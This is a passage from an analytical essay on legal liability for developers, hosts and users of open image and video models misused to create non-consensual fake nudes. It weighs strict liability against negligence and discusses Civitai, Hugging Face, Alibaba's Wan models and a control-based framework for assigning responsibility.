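Legal risk did not seem to deter the participants much. They talked at length about owning their models and getting credit for them. Several had collected pictures from the internet without confirmed licences, and some considered this more or less fair use. Six shared models only in private channels with people they trusted. These groups punished members who copied each other's work, but at least one did not strictly enforce rules against explicit models unless a member was harmed.

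If public sites become stricter, more sharing may move into private groups, where neither F nor a regulator can see it. Kang and colleagues did not measure this, and participants had other reasons to share privately, such as avoiding harsh comments. The sample was also small, and its members were probably more respectable than average. In pilot interviews, the researchers noticed people giving answers they thought would sound responsible.

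### Have the predicted effects appeared?

Critics of liability most often predict that developers will publish fewer models. The totals show no sign of this. Hugging Face hosts more than 3 million models, according to NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company for about $12.9 billion. Hugging Face had been worth about $4.5 billion a year earlier, so the risk of hosting strangers' models evidently did not deter a well-advised buyer. But most of the 3 million are variations on other people's models, and the total doesn't show whether a company withheld an important model because of legal risk. A better test would record which releases the large developers cancelled and why, though companies rarely announce this.

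A related prediction is that developers will keep models on their own servers, as Mojica-Hanke and colleagues advise under German law. Alibaba did something like this in September 2025, when it launched Wan 2.5 as a hosted service after publishing the weights of earlier versions. The obvious explanation is commercial, because a company can charge for each video it generates on its own servers. American lawyers might not recommend hosting, because American copyright and accomplice law give developers some reason to avoid contact with users.

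There is more support for the claim that regulation favours large firms. Civitai left Britain because it thought compliance would cost too much for a company its size, while Hugging Face stayed. The comparison is imperfect because Civitai hosts far more pornography and so had more to do to comply. But Civitai's experience with payment companies suggests that compliance can give an advantage to firms that can afford it. Civitai now pays for several layers of scanning, which a new competitor would have to match before it could accept credit cards.

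The most popular open video models already come from China, but that isn't evidence that developers are moving to places where Western courts can't easily reach them. Wan 2.x accounted for 62% of the search hits for sexual video models that Kamachee and colleagues counted on Civitai and a site that archives its deleted models. Wan's developer, Alibaba, is a Chinese company that was always going to release its models from China. Alibaba also has customers and assets in Europe, so regulators there could fine it. Files have moved much more readily than developers, as the copies of Civitai's adapters show.

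The remaining worry is that liability will fall on people who can't pay. F may win a judgment of $150,000 against B and collect almost nothing. A defendant's lack of money also weakens deterrence, more under some rules than others. Suppose the hypothetical model from earlier causes $40 million of harm, and a filter would prevent 60% of it and cost A $1 million, but A has only $2 million.

| | A's position without the filter | A's position with the filter |
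|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Owes $40 million and loses everything | Owes $16 million and loses everything |
| Negligence | Owes $40 million and loses everything | Owes nothing and keeps $1 million |

Under strict liability, A goes bankrupt either way, so it gains nothing by paying for the filter. Under negligence, the filter saves the company if a court accepts it as reasonable care. A developer with $100 million would buy the filter under both rules. Negligence is therefore better at getting small developers to take precautions, though it leaves the victims of the remaining 40% with no claim against A. Compulsory insurance could help those victims, but a hobbyist like B would probably stop publishing, or publish anonymously, rather than buy a policy.

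### Control or effectiveness?

The founder of Drupal, an open-source system for building websites, argues in *Responsibility follows control* that each party should answer for the choices it controlled. Developers choose how to train and test a model and whether to release it, and hosts choose how to check uploads. Product companies choose what their products can do, and users choose whether to misuse them. He compares this with drunk driving, where the law sets standards for car makers, licenses drivers, and in many American states lets victims sue the bar that kept serving a drunk customer.

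He would let a government block a release only if the model made mass-casualty harm much easier and blocking it would actually reduce the danger. Fake nudes would not justify blocking a release, because he expressly excludes ordinary abuse. A could therefore publish its image model but would still be accountable for how it had trained and tested the model.

The principle is fair to A in that it doesn't blame A for E's decision to undress F. But it becomes a loophole if control means only control at the moment of harm, which A lacks only because A gave it up. A better reading, which the essay supports, counts releasing the weights and leaving nudity in the training data as choices A controlled.

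Kamachee and colleagues focus on the bottlenecks, developers and hosts, because they expect intervention there to achieve the most. The host Civitai deleted 50,000 models with one policy change, whereas suing thousands of anonymous uploaders would take decades.

The Next Web's *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (2026) sets out the usual reply, which is that a repository neither builds these tools nor sells them for this purpose, and that holding it responsible for its users would mean doing the same to GitHub and every cloud company. This is a good argument against making a host liable for merely storing a file, but it is much weaker once the host has a list of files that break its own rules. Senator Hassan's letter to Hugging Face, published by the Joint Economic Committee, cites a 2025 article by Bao Kham Chau and George He, who take this middle position and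 argue that companies controlling the infrastructure should take reasonable steps after they learn of harm.

The two approaches lead to similar duties for C and D, which can still act when a complaint arrives. The approaches differ more over A. If filtering works poorly against people who retrain a model, A's precautions achieve less than a host's, but A still controlled the decision to skip them. Effectiveness alone is also a poor guide to blame. The payment companies may have done more than any court to remove models of real people from Civitai, but they did not make, host or use the models. They were also not accountable to anyone for the result. A court can consider whether a model was for satire or whether its subject had agreed, but Civitai's ban removed fan art of Indiana Jones along with the fake nudes.
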